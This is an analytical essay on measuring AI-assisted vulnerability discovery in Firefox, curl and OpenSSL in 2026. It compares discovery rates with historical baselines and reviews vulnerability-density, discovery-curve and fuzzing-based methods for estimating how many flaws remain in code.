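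A total of 74 High-rated bugs would be 29% of the 258 bugs Mozilla fixed in 2025. In Firefox 153 and 154, 33 of the 114 records outside roll-ups, also 29%, are rated High, so 74 is a plausible count of bugs if those fixed in 2025 had a similar mix of severities. But the bugs Mozilla finds internally may be more serious than those outsiders find. Six of the seven roll-ups in the same two releases are rated High, as were two thirds of the 271 Mythos bugs. If two thirds of the 2025 fixes had been High, the total would have been 172, and Anthropic's 14 would be 8% of it.

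Even on the favourable reading, comparing two weeks with a year obscures the speed of discovery. A year is about 26 times as long, so the claim is easier to judge as a rate.

| 2025 baseline | Fixed per fortnight | Found by Opus 4.6 in a fortnight | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 High (implied by the claim) | 2.8 | 14 | 4.9 |
| 172 High (if two thirds were High) | 6.6 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 258 of all severities | 9.9 | 22 | 2.2 |

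The model thus found high-severity bugs two to five times as fast as Mozilla had been fixing them from all sources. That is impressive for one outside team, and arguably more impressive than "almost a fifth" sounds. But the comparison doesn't control for effort, and a good human team might also beat the yearly average during a two-week audit.

The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, including the 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes the other 90 as ordinary bugs. Some of the less serious ones were assertion failures, in which a program's internal checks fail, and these overlapped with what fuzzers usually find. The search also found logic errors of kinds that the fuzzers had missed. These errors are better evidence of something new than the total number of reports, since fuzzers had been running on Firefox for years.

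Anthropic had first tested the model on old Firefox vulnerabilities, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. The team did not rely on this result because the training data could have included descriptions of those flaws. Searching the current version of Firefox avoided this contamination problem.

According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), its engineers went on to find dozens more vulnerabilities in the same quarter, and its bug bounty began to favour novel, high-impact research in response to the growing volume of AI-assisted reports. Outside reports from spring 2026 onwards therefore came in under different incentives from those of 2025.

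### curl's yearly record

Curl's record is longer and messier. The figures in the table below come from blog posts and weekly emails by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, six years to April 2025 | 87 | 15% | 13 |
| 2024 | 86 | 15–16% | about 13 |
| 2025 | 181 | 5–8% | 9 published |
| 2026 | about one a day in spring | 15–16% in April | 67 published by mid-October |

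The six-year average comes from the curl bug bounty, for which Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, lists the yearly report totals. Multiplying the 2024 total by that year's confirmed share gives about 13 vulnerabilities. *A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025) lists nine published CVEs for 2025, or 5% of the reports. Adding six that were waiting for a January release raises the share to 8%.

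Curl's count of published vulnerabilities rose by 36 in the first half of 2026, from 170 to 206, including a record 18 in a single release, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*. The next release added nine, and the October batch of 22, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, brings the year's total to 67. By late November the maintainers had confirmed 81, including some not yet published, according to daniel.haxx.se.

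The number of reports sent to curl would have been a poor measure of vulnerability discovery in 2025. It doubled because people sent in many worthless AI-written reports, while the number of published vulnerabilities fell below average. In 2026 the number of reports doubled again, but their quality recovered. Stenberg wrote in April that nearly every report now involved AI and that most were very good.

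Like Firefox, curl has several possible rate ratios. Its 67 vulnerabilities by mid-October are 9.5 times the number expected from the 2025 rate and 6.6 times the number expected from the six-year average. The six-year average is a better baseline for comparing AI with people, because AI tools were already in use on curl in the second half of 2025. AI-powered tools found all three vulnerabilities waiting for publication that December, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

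A tougher baseline is 2016, when curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities, the most of any year before 2026. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, attributes this partly to a security audit. The ratio against that year's rate is 3.5. This is the closest curl's history comes to a comparison with a serious human search, but there are no figures for hours or cost in 2016, and the code was smaller and less thoroughly searched than it is now.

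The surge is much harder to see among the most serious flaws. The curl project published only two High vulnerabilities between 2021 and September 2026, then one more in October, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code. An Anthropic researcher found the October flaw with the company's AI scanning service. But this single case can't show that the rate of High vulnerabilities has risen, because at the earlier rate there was a reasonable chance of seeing one in 2026 without any new tool.

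curl's reporting process also changed several times. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again* that the project stopped paying bounties and moved reporting to GitHub at the end of January 2026, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March. It took no reports in July, and since 26 October it has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws in public. Even without bounties, reports soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate, which suggests that searching had become easy enough for people to do it unpaid. Ending the bounties may also have deterred some of the people who sent junk reports, so the improvement in quality may not be due entirely to better models.

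Curl's stricter standard for Low ratings also lowers the 2026 count. Others could judge the same flaws differently, but when one reporter appealed to MITRE after the maintainers rejected a flaw as too unlikely to cause harm, MITRE sided with curl in June.

In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By late May, he projected at least 60 in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). The number of confirmed vulnerabilities passed both figures before the year ended.

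### How earlier searches lower the yield of the next one

Several AI tools searched curl one after another, which makes it a good place to study the effect of search order.

| Search of curl | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, to October 2025 | 809 possible issues | About 15% were real problems |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 confirmed, rated Low |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 confirmed by mid-June |
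| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 confirmed, all rated Low |

ZeroPath makes an AI code scanner, and Trail of Bits is a security consultancy. The figures for their searches come from Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Someone with access to Mythos ran the May scan on about 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report. Of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities it listed, curl's maintainers found that three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimates on daniel.haxx.se that earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, and to perhaps a dozen CVEs.

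The later tool can look worse even if it is better. In an invented example, a program contains 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. Both tools find 80% of any easy flaws still present, but the older tool finds 10% of the hard ones and the newer tool finds 20%. On untouched code, the older tool would find 52 flaws and the newer one 56.

If the older tool goes first and the maintainers fix the 52 flaws it finds, 12 easy flaws and 36 hard ones remain. The newer tool then finds about 10 of the easy flaws and 7 of the hard ones. Its total of 17 is about a third of the older tool's, even though it is better at finding hard flaws and no worse at finding easy ones. If the newer tool had gone first, the older tool would have found only 13. A fair comparison requires running both tools on the same version of the code, without giving either one the other's results.

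Depletion can't be the whole explanation for the Mythos result. Curl's next three releases fixed 49 vulnerabilities, only one of which the May scan had found. A few of the others may have been in code written after May, but flaws in curl typically go unnoticed for six or seven years, so most of the 49 were probably there when Mythos scanned it. The easy flaws may have been gone, but people using other tools still found dozens more.

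The low yield also reflects how the scan was run. Someone with no reason to spend weeks on it made a single pass, and Stenberg suspects that the scan had a high threshold for reporting a problem. More runs with different prompts might have found much more. His conclusion that Mythos was not much better than earlier tools was reasonable for a maintainer looking at that report, but one run is limited evidence of what the model could do with curl.

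The same caution applies to signs that a search is running out of bugs to find. In October 2025, after the first wave from ZeroPath and Aisle, Stenberg saw diminishing returns and thought the easy fixes were mostly done. The following year was by far the busiest in curl's history. Returns had diminished for those tools as people were then using them, but the tools improved and many more people started using them.

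The November scan is hard to compare with the May one because curl had raised its standard for a Low rating in between. Counting real problems of any kind avoids this difficulty. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real, compared with about 15% of the 809 issues a year earlier. Anthropic's service was very good at finding faults in the code but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have reported the same problems if curl had not joined the service. If he is right, the scan mainly changed who reported them and when.

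### OpenSSL and the 12 out of 12

On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all reported by Aisle. The project rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low. Three of the flaws had entered the code between 1998 and 2000. Aisle's staff choose the targets and review the most prominent results, while its AI system searches the code, checks its findings and proposes fixes.

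Before the January 2026 release, OpenSSL had published four vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, three of them from Aisle. The January release contained 12 vulnerabilities, ten of them with 2025 identifiers. Counting by identifier therefore gives 14 for 2025, while counting by publication date moves those ten into 2026.

With numbers this small, a rate ratio is close to arbitrary. The twelve vulnerabilities OpenSSL fixed in January are 36 times a rate of four a year, but the reports had built up since the autumn, and spreading them over four months cuts the ratio to 9. Removing Aisle's own finds from the baseline leaves a single vulnerability, which is too few to divide by. The difference in counts is a safer measure. OpenSSL fixed around ten more vulnerabilities than its recent pace would suggest.

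Aisle's 12 out of 12 drew more attention than the count of 12, but the share is weaker evidence because it depends on how hard everyone else was looking. If nobody else had sent OpenSSL a valid report that winter, a single find would have given Aisle a 100% share. Other searchers had found only one of the previous four vulnerabilities, so the expected number from them over a few months was below one, and zero was not surprising. The result shows that Aisle found far more than others were finding, but not what they would have found if somebody had paid them to search OpenSSL for the same period.

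Another researcher independently reported one of the 12 flaws 33 days after Aisle did, which is direct evidence that it would have been reported even without Aisle.

A searcher's share of the vulnerabilities in a release can also fall while the searcher improves. Aisle had three of the six vulnerabilities in curl's January 2026 release and six of 18 in June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. Its share fell from a half to a third because many others had begun to report flaws in curl. Over about a year, Aisle's finds led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found there. That total, spread over many releases, is better evidence of a productive search than finding every vulnerability in a single release.

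The OpenSSL result does show that the finds were real. OpenSSL's maintainers fix many bugs without assigning a CVE, so the 12 that received one had to pass a fairly strict test set by people with no stake in Aisle's success. Aisle also caught flaws in OpenSSL code that had not yet shipped, which the count leaves out.

### Model, tooling, staff and backlog

Mozilla attributes its sudden success to much more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at using them. Its record can't show how much each contributed, because both the model and the method had changed since its earlier attempts. Those attempts used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to analyse risky code without running it, and false alarms made them impractical. The 2026 harness could test each suspected bug.

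Swapping Mythos into an existing pipeline looks like a cleaner test. In April, Mozilla fixed about 308 bugs that Mythos had found and about 37 that other models had found in the same pipeline. These counts don't show that Mythos is eight times better, because Mozilla does not report how many jobs it ran with each model, and a difference there could favour either one. Opus 4.6 also ran first, which probably lowered its count because the engineers were still adjusting their prompts. Running second probably lowered Mythos's count too, because Opus had already found some of the easier bugs.

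Staff effort rose at the same time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign, and others triaged reports and managed releases. Mozilla can't fix bugs faster than people can write and check the fixes, so April's total of 423 partly reflects how many engineers it assigned to the work. The steady totals of 2025 may likewise reflect steady staffing as much as a steady supply of bugs. Curl has far fewer people, and in May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. A project with less committed maintainers would have confirmed fewer vulnerabilities from the same findings.

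The first thorough search with a new method also finds a backlog of flaws that have accumulated over decades, and it can only do that once. The oldest flaw in curl's June release had been there for more than 25 years. Multiplying Firefox's April total by twelve would give about 5,000 fixes a year, which makes sense as a forecast only if the code contains that many bugs. Once the old flaws are gone, searchers can't keep finding bugs faster than developers introduce them.

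In a reply to Stenberg's April post, a developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic across servers, said he believed his project was clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports afterwards. If he is right, totals should eventually drop below their old level. Neither Firefox nor curl had shown such a drop by the autumn of 2026. But the tools were still improving, and each improvement lets them find more of the old flaws, so the backlog could take years to clear.

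## Estimates of how many vulnerabilities code contains

Searchers found a backlog of old flaws in Firefox and curl in 2026. How long such finds can continue depends on how many flaws are left, which nobody can count directly. Researchers estimate the number from past finds, either by dividing the known flaws by code size or by fitting a curve to the finds and seeing where it levels off. Both methods date from when people and fairly simple tools did the searching, and both depend heavily on how thoroughly those people looked.

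### Vulnerability density

Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, proposed it in 2005 as a counterpart to defect density, which software engineers already used for bugs of all kinds. The true density depends on the total number of vulnerabilities, which is unknown, so in practice people calculate a known density:

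true density = all vulnerabilities / thousands of lines of code

known density = vulnerabilities found so far / thousands of lines of code

Windows 95 had about 15 million lines of code and 50 known vulnerabilities by January 2005, so its known vulnerability density was 50 / 15,000, or 0.0033 per thousand lines. The residual density is the total density minus the known density, and it covers flaws that nobody has reported yet.

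The Windows figures in the table below come from Alhazmi and colleagues, and the Red Hat figures come from Alhazmi and Malaiya's *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* covers OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) covers Tomcat, a web server for Java programs. The curl figure is the total number of vulnerabilities the project had published by mid-October 2026, divided by the 178,000 lines in the Mythos scan.

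| Software | Million lines | Known vulnerabilities | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | 40 | 88 | 0.0022 |
| Windows 95 | 15 | 50 | 0.0033 |
| Windows 98 | 18 | 66 | 0.0037 |
| Windows 2000 | 35 | 170 | 0.0049 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 118 | 0.0069 |
| OpenBSD 2.3 | 10.1 | 87 | 0.0086 |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 179 | 0.0112 |
| Tomcat 6.0 | about 0.34 | 24 | 0.07 |
| curl | 0.178 | 237 | 1.3 |

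The highest density, for curl, is about 600 times the lowest, for a Microsoft operating system, but the gap reflects more than how careful the programmers were. Nearly all of curl handles data from a network, whereas much of an operating system never touches outside input. Curl's total also covers decades of searching and includes flaws in code that the project has since replaced. Windows XP had been on sale for only three years, and Alhazmi and colleagues expected its density to rise. Windows NT had about three times the density of Windows 95, and they suggest this is because NT was a server system, with more code exposed to outsiders and probably more testing.

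Known density is a lower bound on the true density, since every new find raises it while the size of the code barely changes. Curl's known density rose 39%, from 0.96 at the start of 2026 to 1.33 by mid-October, but most of the newly found vulnerabilities had probably been in the code for years.

The vulnerability density of one program is also a poor predictor of how many flaws another contains. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* describes a model that predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per thousand lines for Tomcat, less than a tenth of the observed density. Code size is a weak predictor even within one project. OpenBSD versions 2.4 and 2.8 each added or changed about 400,000 lines, and people later found 14 vulnerabilities in the 2.4 changes and none in the 2.8 changes.

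A different approach estimates the number of vulnerabilities from the total number of defects. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of three to six defects per thousand lines for well-written code, and Alhazmi and colleagues cite guesses that 1% or 5% of defects are vulnerabilities. Applied to OpenBSD's 10.1 million lines, these figures give about 300 to 3,000 vulnerabilities, of which people had found 87 by late 2005. This tenfold range is too wide to show whether an AI system that finds another 50 has found nearly all that remain.

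### Reading a total from a curve

Discovery models use the timing of finds instead of the size of the code. The best known is the Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic model, which assumes that finds start slowly while a product is new, speed up as it becomes popular, and slow down again as users move to a newer version and fewer flaws remain. If Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t, the model sets the discovery rate to:

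dΩ/dt = A × Ω × (B − Ω)

The factor Ω makes the rate grow at first. It stands in for the product's rising popularity, which attracts searchers. The factor (B − Ω) is the number of vulnerabilities left to find, and it pulls the rate down towards zero. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

Ω(t) = B / (B × C × e^(−A×B×t) + 1)

B is the plateau, the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find. A sets how fast the curve climbs, and a larger C means fewer finds at the start. Discovery is fastest when half of B has been found, at A × B² / 4 finds per unit of time.

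To estimate the total number of vulnerabilities, an analyst chooses the values of A, B and C that bring the curve closest to the recorded finds. B is the estimated total, and subtracting the finds so far gives the number supposedly left. For Firefox 3.0, a fit to the first 30 months of data gave an estimated total of 183.

The estimate of B, the curve's plateau, is only as reliable as the bend in the curve. When Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the model to Windows XP, the number of vulnerabilities found was still rising in a nearly straight line, which is compatible with almost any plateau that is high enough. The Windows 95 curve had a clear bend, but the bend is hard to interpret. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the levelling-off "both to reduced attention and a smaller pool" of remaining flaws, and the model has no separate term for attention. If everybody stopped looking for flaws in a program,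 its curve would flatten and the fitted B would settle close to the number already found.

### How well the models predicted later finds

A curve with three adjustable parameters can often fit past data without being able to predict what comes next. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, therefore tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They refitted each model month by month, using only the data up to that month, and checked it against later months, fitting more than 32,000 curves in total.

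Two of the models failed outright. A straight line, which assumes the background rate continues, did best during a release's first year, and the logistic model did best from month 13 to month 36. No model described releases more than three years old well, and none could predict 24 months ahead for releases of any age.

The pass mark was also low. A good fit scored 1 and an inconclusive fit scored 0.5, and a model needed an average of 0.5 to pass. The logistic model fitted well in 39% of 3,895 cases, was inconclusive in 38% and failed in 23%. These fits were tested on the same data used to fit the model.

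The choice of vulnerability records matters too. In an earlier test, Nguyen and Massacci got more stable results from flaws that the vendor's own advisories confirmed (*An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, 2012).

These tests covered only browsers, so the models might do better on other software. But they did worst on old, heavily searched programs, and most programs in the main AI claims are of that kind. The simple background rate is about as good as anything more elaborate for a baseline of a few months. None of these models has a track record that justifies using its plateau to estimate the total number of flaws in a mature program.

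### Does searching use up the supply?

If a program contains a limited number of findable flaws, people should find fewer of them in the same code over time. Rescorla's 2005 journal article, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a US government database of published vulnerabilities, analyzing the data in two ways, and couldn't find it.

He first followed four operating systems from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant fall in the discovery rate for any of them. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the vulnerabilities produced a downward trend, but partly because the study period was too short to include discoveries of recent flaws many years after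 they entered the code. Even that favourable reading implied that half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years.

Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, not that the rate was constant. The samples were small, with 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. Three of the four systems had a downward slope, but the uncertainty was so large that the true slope could have been steep or zero. The database also recorded affected versions unreliably, which made it hard to tell when a flaw had entered the code.

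Ozment and Schechter tried to fix that last problem. They chose OpenBSD because every change to its source code was on record, and because a decline ought to show up there if it showed up anywhere. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each one first appeared. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already present in version 2.3, the first in the study. About 61% of the code in the final version studied also dated from version 2.3.

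Only the foundational vulnerabilities can show depletion, since no new ones could enter that group. People reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A separate test of whether the gaps between reports were lengthening became statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

"Milk or Wine" also tried seven models from reliability engineering, and one of them, Musa's logarithmic model, passed its checks. The model put the expected discovery rate at 0.051 a day at the start of the study period and 0.024 at the end, or about 19 and 9 a year. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. The 67.6% estimate is much less reliable than the estimated decline in the discovery rate. In the logarithmic model that Alhazmi and Malaiya describe under Musa's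 name, the cumulative number of vulnerabilities rises without limit. If this is the same model, it has no final total from which to calculate a percentage.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A drop from 58 to 28 between halves of a seven-and-a-half-year period is roughly a halving every three and a half years. That is slower than the two and a half years Rescorla got from his most favourable reading, so he could easily have missed a decline like OpenBSD's in his data. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, who co-wrote the OpenBSD study, overestimated the speed of depletion. Ozment now tells readers to use the 2006 results, in which depletion starts later and is slower.

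Neither study measured search effort, so OpenBSD's rate may have fallen partly because fewer people were examining its old code by 2005. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes might mean that there were fewer flaws, and so fewer people were needed to fix them, or that fewer people were working.

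Later evidence favours a slow decline. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox data from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable over time, though today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) accepts the decline in OpenBSD but notes that a falling rate need not reach zero, because new code keeps adding vulnerabilities.

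### How long flaws survive

Half of OpenBSD's foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find. The true median is longer because the calculation counts time only from 1998, even for flaws introduced years earlier, and leaves out flaws that nobody had found by 2005. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues as further evidence that vulnerabilities in open-source code can survive for years.

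All lifetime figures leave out undiscovered flaws, so a new method of finding flaws can raise the figures. If a tool finds dozens of 15-year-old bugs, the average lifetime rises even though the code has not changed.

Google's Android figures are indirect evidence that old code yields fewer flaws over time. According to Lbath and colleagues, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Memory-safe languages prevent such errors, but the main evidence for them concerns new code, so much of the older code was probably still in use. If people had kept finding as many memory errors as in 2019, other kinds of vulnerability would have had to increase about thirteenfold to bring the share down that far. It is much more likely that people were finding fewer memory errors. However, part of the drop may come from Google replacing old code, and the figures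 end before the surge of 2026.

Lbath and colleagues counted reported bugs that were rated High or Critical and had been in the code for at least ten years. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these bugs per month as in 2025. The increase appeared in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with known release dates.

Most of that increase followed the overall rise in published vulnerabilities. Among records with a known bug age, the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so searchers were finding far more bugs of every age. GitHub's backlog of old advisories may also have inflated the figure for open-source packages, but it can't explain the rise in the kernel or Windows.

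Lbath and colleagues could date the bug in most kernel records but in only 2 to 3% of the rest, because few records identify the release that introduced a flaw. Software with records that do may be unusual in other ways, including how much attention it gets from people with AI tools. For most commercial software, nobody outside the vendor knows whether old bugs are being found faster.

Still, those ten-year-old bugs were all in the code the whole time people were fitting curves to past discoveries. Any curve that plateaued too low to include them underestimated the number of bugs in the code.

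### When a new method overturns a plateau

In an invented example, a library of 400,000 lines has a long and tidy record that follows the logistic model, with B at 120.

| Years since release | Vulnerabilities found so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 44 |
| 6 | 79 |
| 8 | 104 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 12 | 118 |

After 12 years, the model fits the data almost perfectly. It predicts that two vulnerabilities remain and that people will find about one of them in the coming year. In year 13, someone runs a new kind of tool on the library, and the maintainers confirm 80 more vulnerabilities, all in code at least five years old.

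The known total is now 198, and the known density has risen from 0.30 to 0.50 per thousand lines. The library always contained more than 120 flaws, and the plateau showed only how many the earlier searchers could find with the tools and time they had. Refitting the model doesn't help much, because the new finds form a single jump and the curve has not levelled off again, so the true total could be 200 or 2,000.

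The old curve still has a use as a forecast of what the same people would have found if they had carried on as before, and it may have been a good one. As a counterfactual baseline, it gives about one find for year 13, so the excess is 79. A developer can fairly report that the tool found far more than the usual searchers were on course to find.

The curve can't show why the searchers had stopped finding flaws. The remaining 80 may have been beyond their methods, or most of the searchers may have lost interest in year 8, when a competing library became popular. In the second case, a month of ordinary auditing might have turned up half of the 80. Only a matched-effort baseline can distinguish between these explanations.

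Other estimates of hidden flaws have a similar limitation. The overlap between two searchers' finds, or the pattern of rare bugs in a fuzzing run, can suggest how many more flaws those methods could find, but the estimates leave out flaws that none of the methods can reach.

### Will the surge end?

Some practitioners expect the surge of 2026 to pass once AI tools have searched existing code. Others, including the developers Alex Gaynor and Daniel Stenberg, argue that fixing bugs one at a time does not lead to bug-free software. Lbath and colleagues trace the disagreement to an older question, which the security writer Bruce Schneier framed as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left, whereas even thousands of fixes hardly matter if they are plentiful.

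OpenBSD provides the best evidence for an eventual decline, and the Android figures also support one. Curl provides weaker evidence. Later scans confirmed few vulnerabilities in it, but other searchers kept finding dozens.

But OpenBSD also shows how long a sweep can take. Its developers had audited the code extensively before the study began and fixed numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. People then found 87 more in the code that was left over seven and a half years, and the rate of discovery had only halved by the end. Rescorla gives the similar example of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins, where vulnerabilities from the original code survived its own team's audits.

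By October 2026, public records showed no sign that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was running out. The number of vulnerabilities published each month was still rising, and old, severe bugs were still appearing at many times their earlier rate wherever Lbath and colleagues could date them. This is only weak evidence against an eventual end, because a half-finished sweep would also produce rising counts and many old bugs. It does count against the prediction that the sweep would be over by autumn.

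Lbath and colleagues also sketched how the surge might fade. Records that credit an AI system had been growing 8.8-fold a year (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). In their scenario, that growth slows to a peak and the records then decline, halving every 10 to 24 months, based partly on what happened after developers first introduced fuzzing and audits. The date of the peak comes from the expectations of three practitioners, so the scenario can't independently support those expectations. It also assumes that AI search will behave like a single new method that eventually stops finding new bugs, although the tools are still improving.

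New code will keep adding flaws even if the backlog clears. OpenBSD gives a rough idea of how many. Besides the 87 old vulnerabilities, people found 53 in code added during the study, or about seven a year. They were still finding nine a year in the old code at the end, nearly the same rate, so removing every old flaw would have cut OpenBSD's total by only about half.

As a backlog of undiscovered bugs runs out, the age of newly reported bugs should show it before the totals do. Old bugs should make up a shrinking share of new reports, even if fast-growing new code keeps the totals high. In the software where Lbath and colleagues could measure that share, it was higher in late 2026 than in 2025.

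## Discovery curves from fuzzing

Published vulnerability records rarely include search effort, so when discoveries decline, it is hard to tell whether fewer bugs remain or people have lost interest in looking. Fuzzing is an exception because a fuzzer counts every input it tries. Researchers can plot a discovery curve, the cumulative number of distinct bugs found, against measured effort. They can also see what happens when a new automated method is first applied to old code, as when an AI system first scans a project.

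### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A fuzzer can't call a library on its own. Somebody first has to write a harness, also known as a fuzz target. This is a short function that takes arbitrary bytes, turns them into whatever the library expects and runs the code under test. The fuzzer also needs a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image library. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the loop that follows:

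1. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and changes it at random, for instance by flipping a bit.
2. It runs the program on the changed input and records which parts of the code ran.
3. If the program crashes or fails in some other way, the fuzzer reports the error and the input that caused it.
4. If there was no error but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.
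5. The loop repeats until the time runs out.

The fourth step is why people call this method coverage-guided. An input that gets slightly further into the program becomes the starting point for others, so the fuzzer gradually reaches deeper code.

Many memory errors have no visible effect when they happen. For example, a program that reads memory it has already released often keeps running. Sanitizers are checks built into a program for testing that make it crash when such an error occurs, so the fuzzer can detect it. AddressSanitizer detects invalid memory reads and writes, and other sanitizers detect uninitialised values or undefined arithmetic. No standard sanitizer detects that a program has accepted the wrong password, which is a logic error. This limitation helps explain how Anthropic's model found logic errors in Firefox after years of fuzzing.

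### What CPU-hours leave out

The CPU-hours spent fuzzing a program measure only effort through its existing harnesses. Code that no harness reaches has not been fuzzed, even if the total runs to millions of CPU-hours, so a large total can make an AI find in that code sound more impressive than it should.

The amount of code that fuzzers don't reach can also grow. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, looked at 2,247 coverage reports for the encryption library mbedtls. The codebase grew steadily, but the number of lines the fuzzers ran barely changed.

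Running a line of code thousands of times doesn't test everything it can do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Its H.264 decoder numbers the slices that make up each video frame and stores the numbers in a table. The largest number the table can hold is 65,535, which is also used to mean "no slice here". In a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder mistakes an empty position for part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

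Real frames have only a few slices. Fuzzers had probably run these lines many times, but adding one more slice gives a fuzzer little sign of progress, so nothing guided them towards 65,536 slices. FFmpeg had already been fuzzed heavily. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had reported more than 400 bugs in it by September 2024, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). The flaw is good evidence that Mythos can find bugs that fuzzers miss, though Anthropic doesn't consider it critical and thinks it would be hard to exploit.

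A large total of CPU-hours is evidence that few bugs remain that the existing harnesses would trigger fairly often. At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer runs 3.6 trillion inputs in a million CPU-hours. That gives it about a 97% chance of finding a bug that one random input in a trillion triggers, but only about a 4% chance if one in 100 trillion does.

### Estimating what the same fuzzer would still find

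Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats bug finding as an ecologist treats a survey of a rainforest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is whatever the program did in response, such as following a particular path through the code or crashing. Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they haven't caught yet, and Böhme borrows their formulas. The most useful is the Good-Turing estimate:

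chance that the next input shows something new ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs so far

A survey nearly missed any species it recorded only once, so if there are many of these, it probably missed many others that are just as rare.

Böhme's example is a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
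| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

Multiplying the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new path by the number of inputs so far gives the number of paths seen exactly once. Running the fuzzer for the same length of time again should therefore reveal at most about that many new paths. After 12 hours the limit was 447, and the next 12 hours revealed about 150.

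The last row needs an estimate of the total number of paths:

estimated total = paths found + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen once and 70 seen twice, so the estimated total was 4,944 + 447² / 140, or about 6,370. This estimate was much less reliable than the estimated chance of finding a new path. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high. The 24-hour estimate, about 5,200, was too low, since AFL later found more paths than that.

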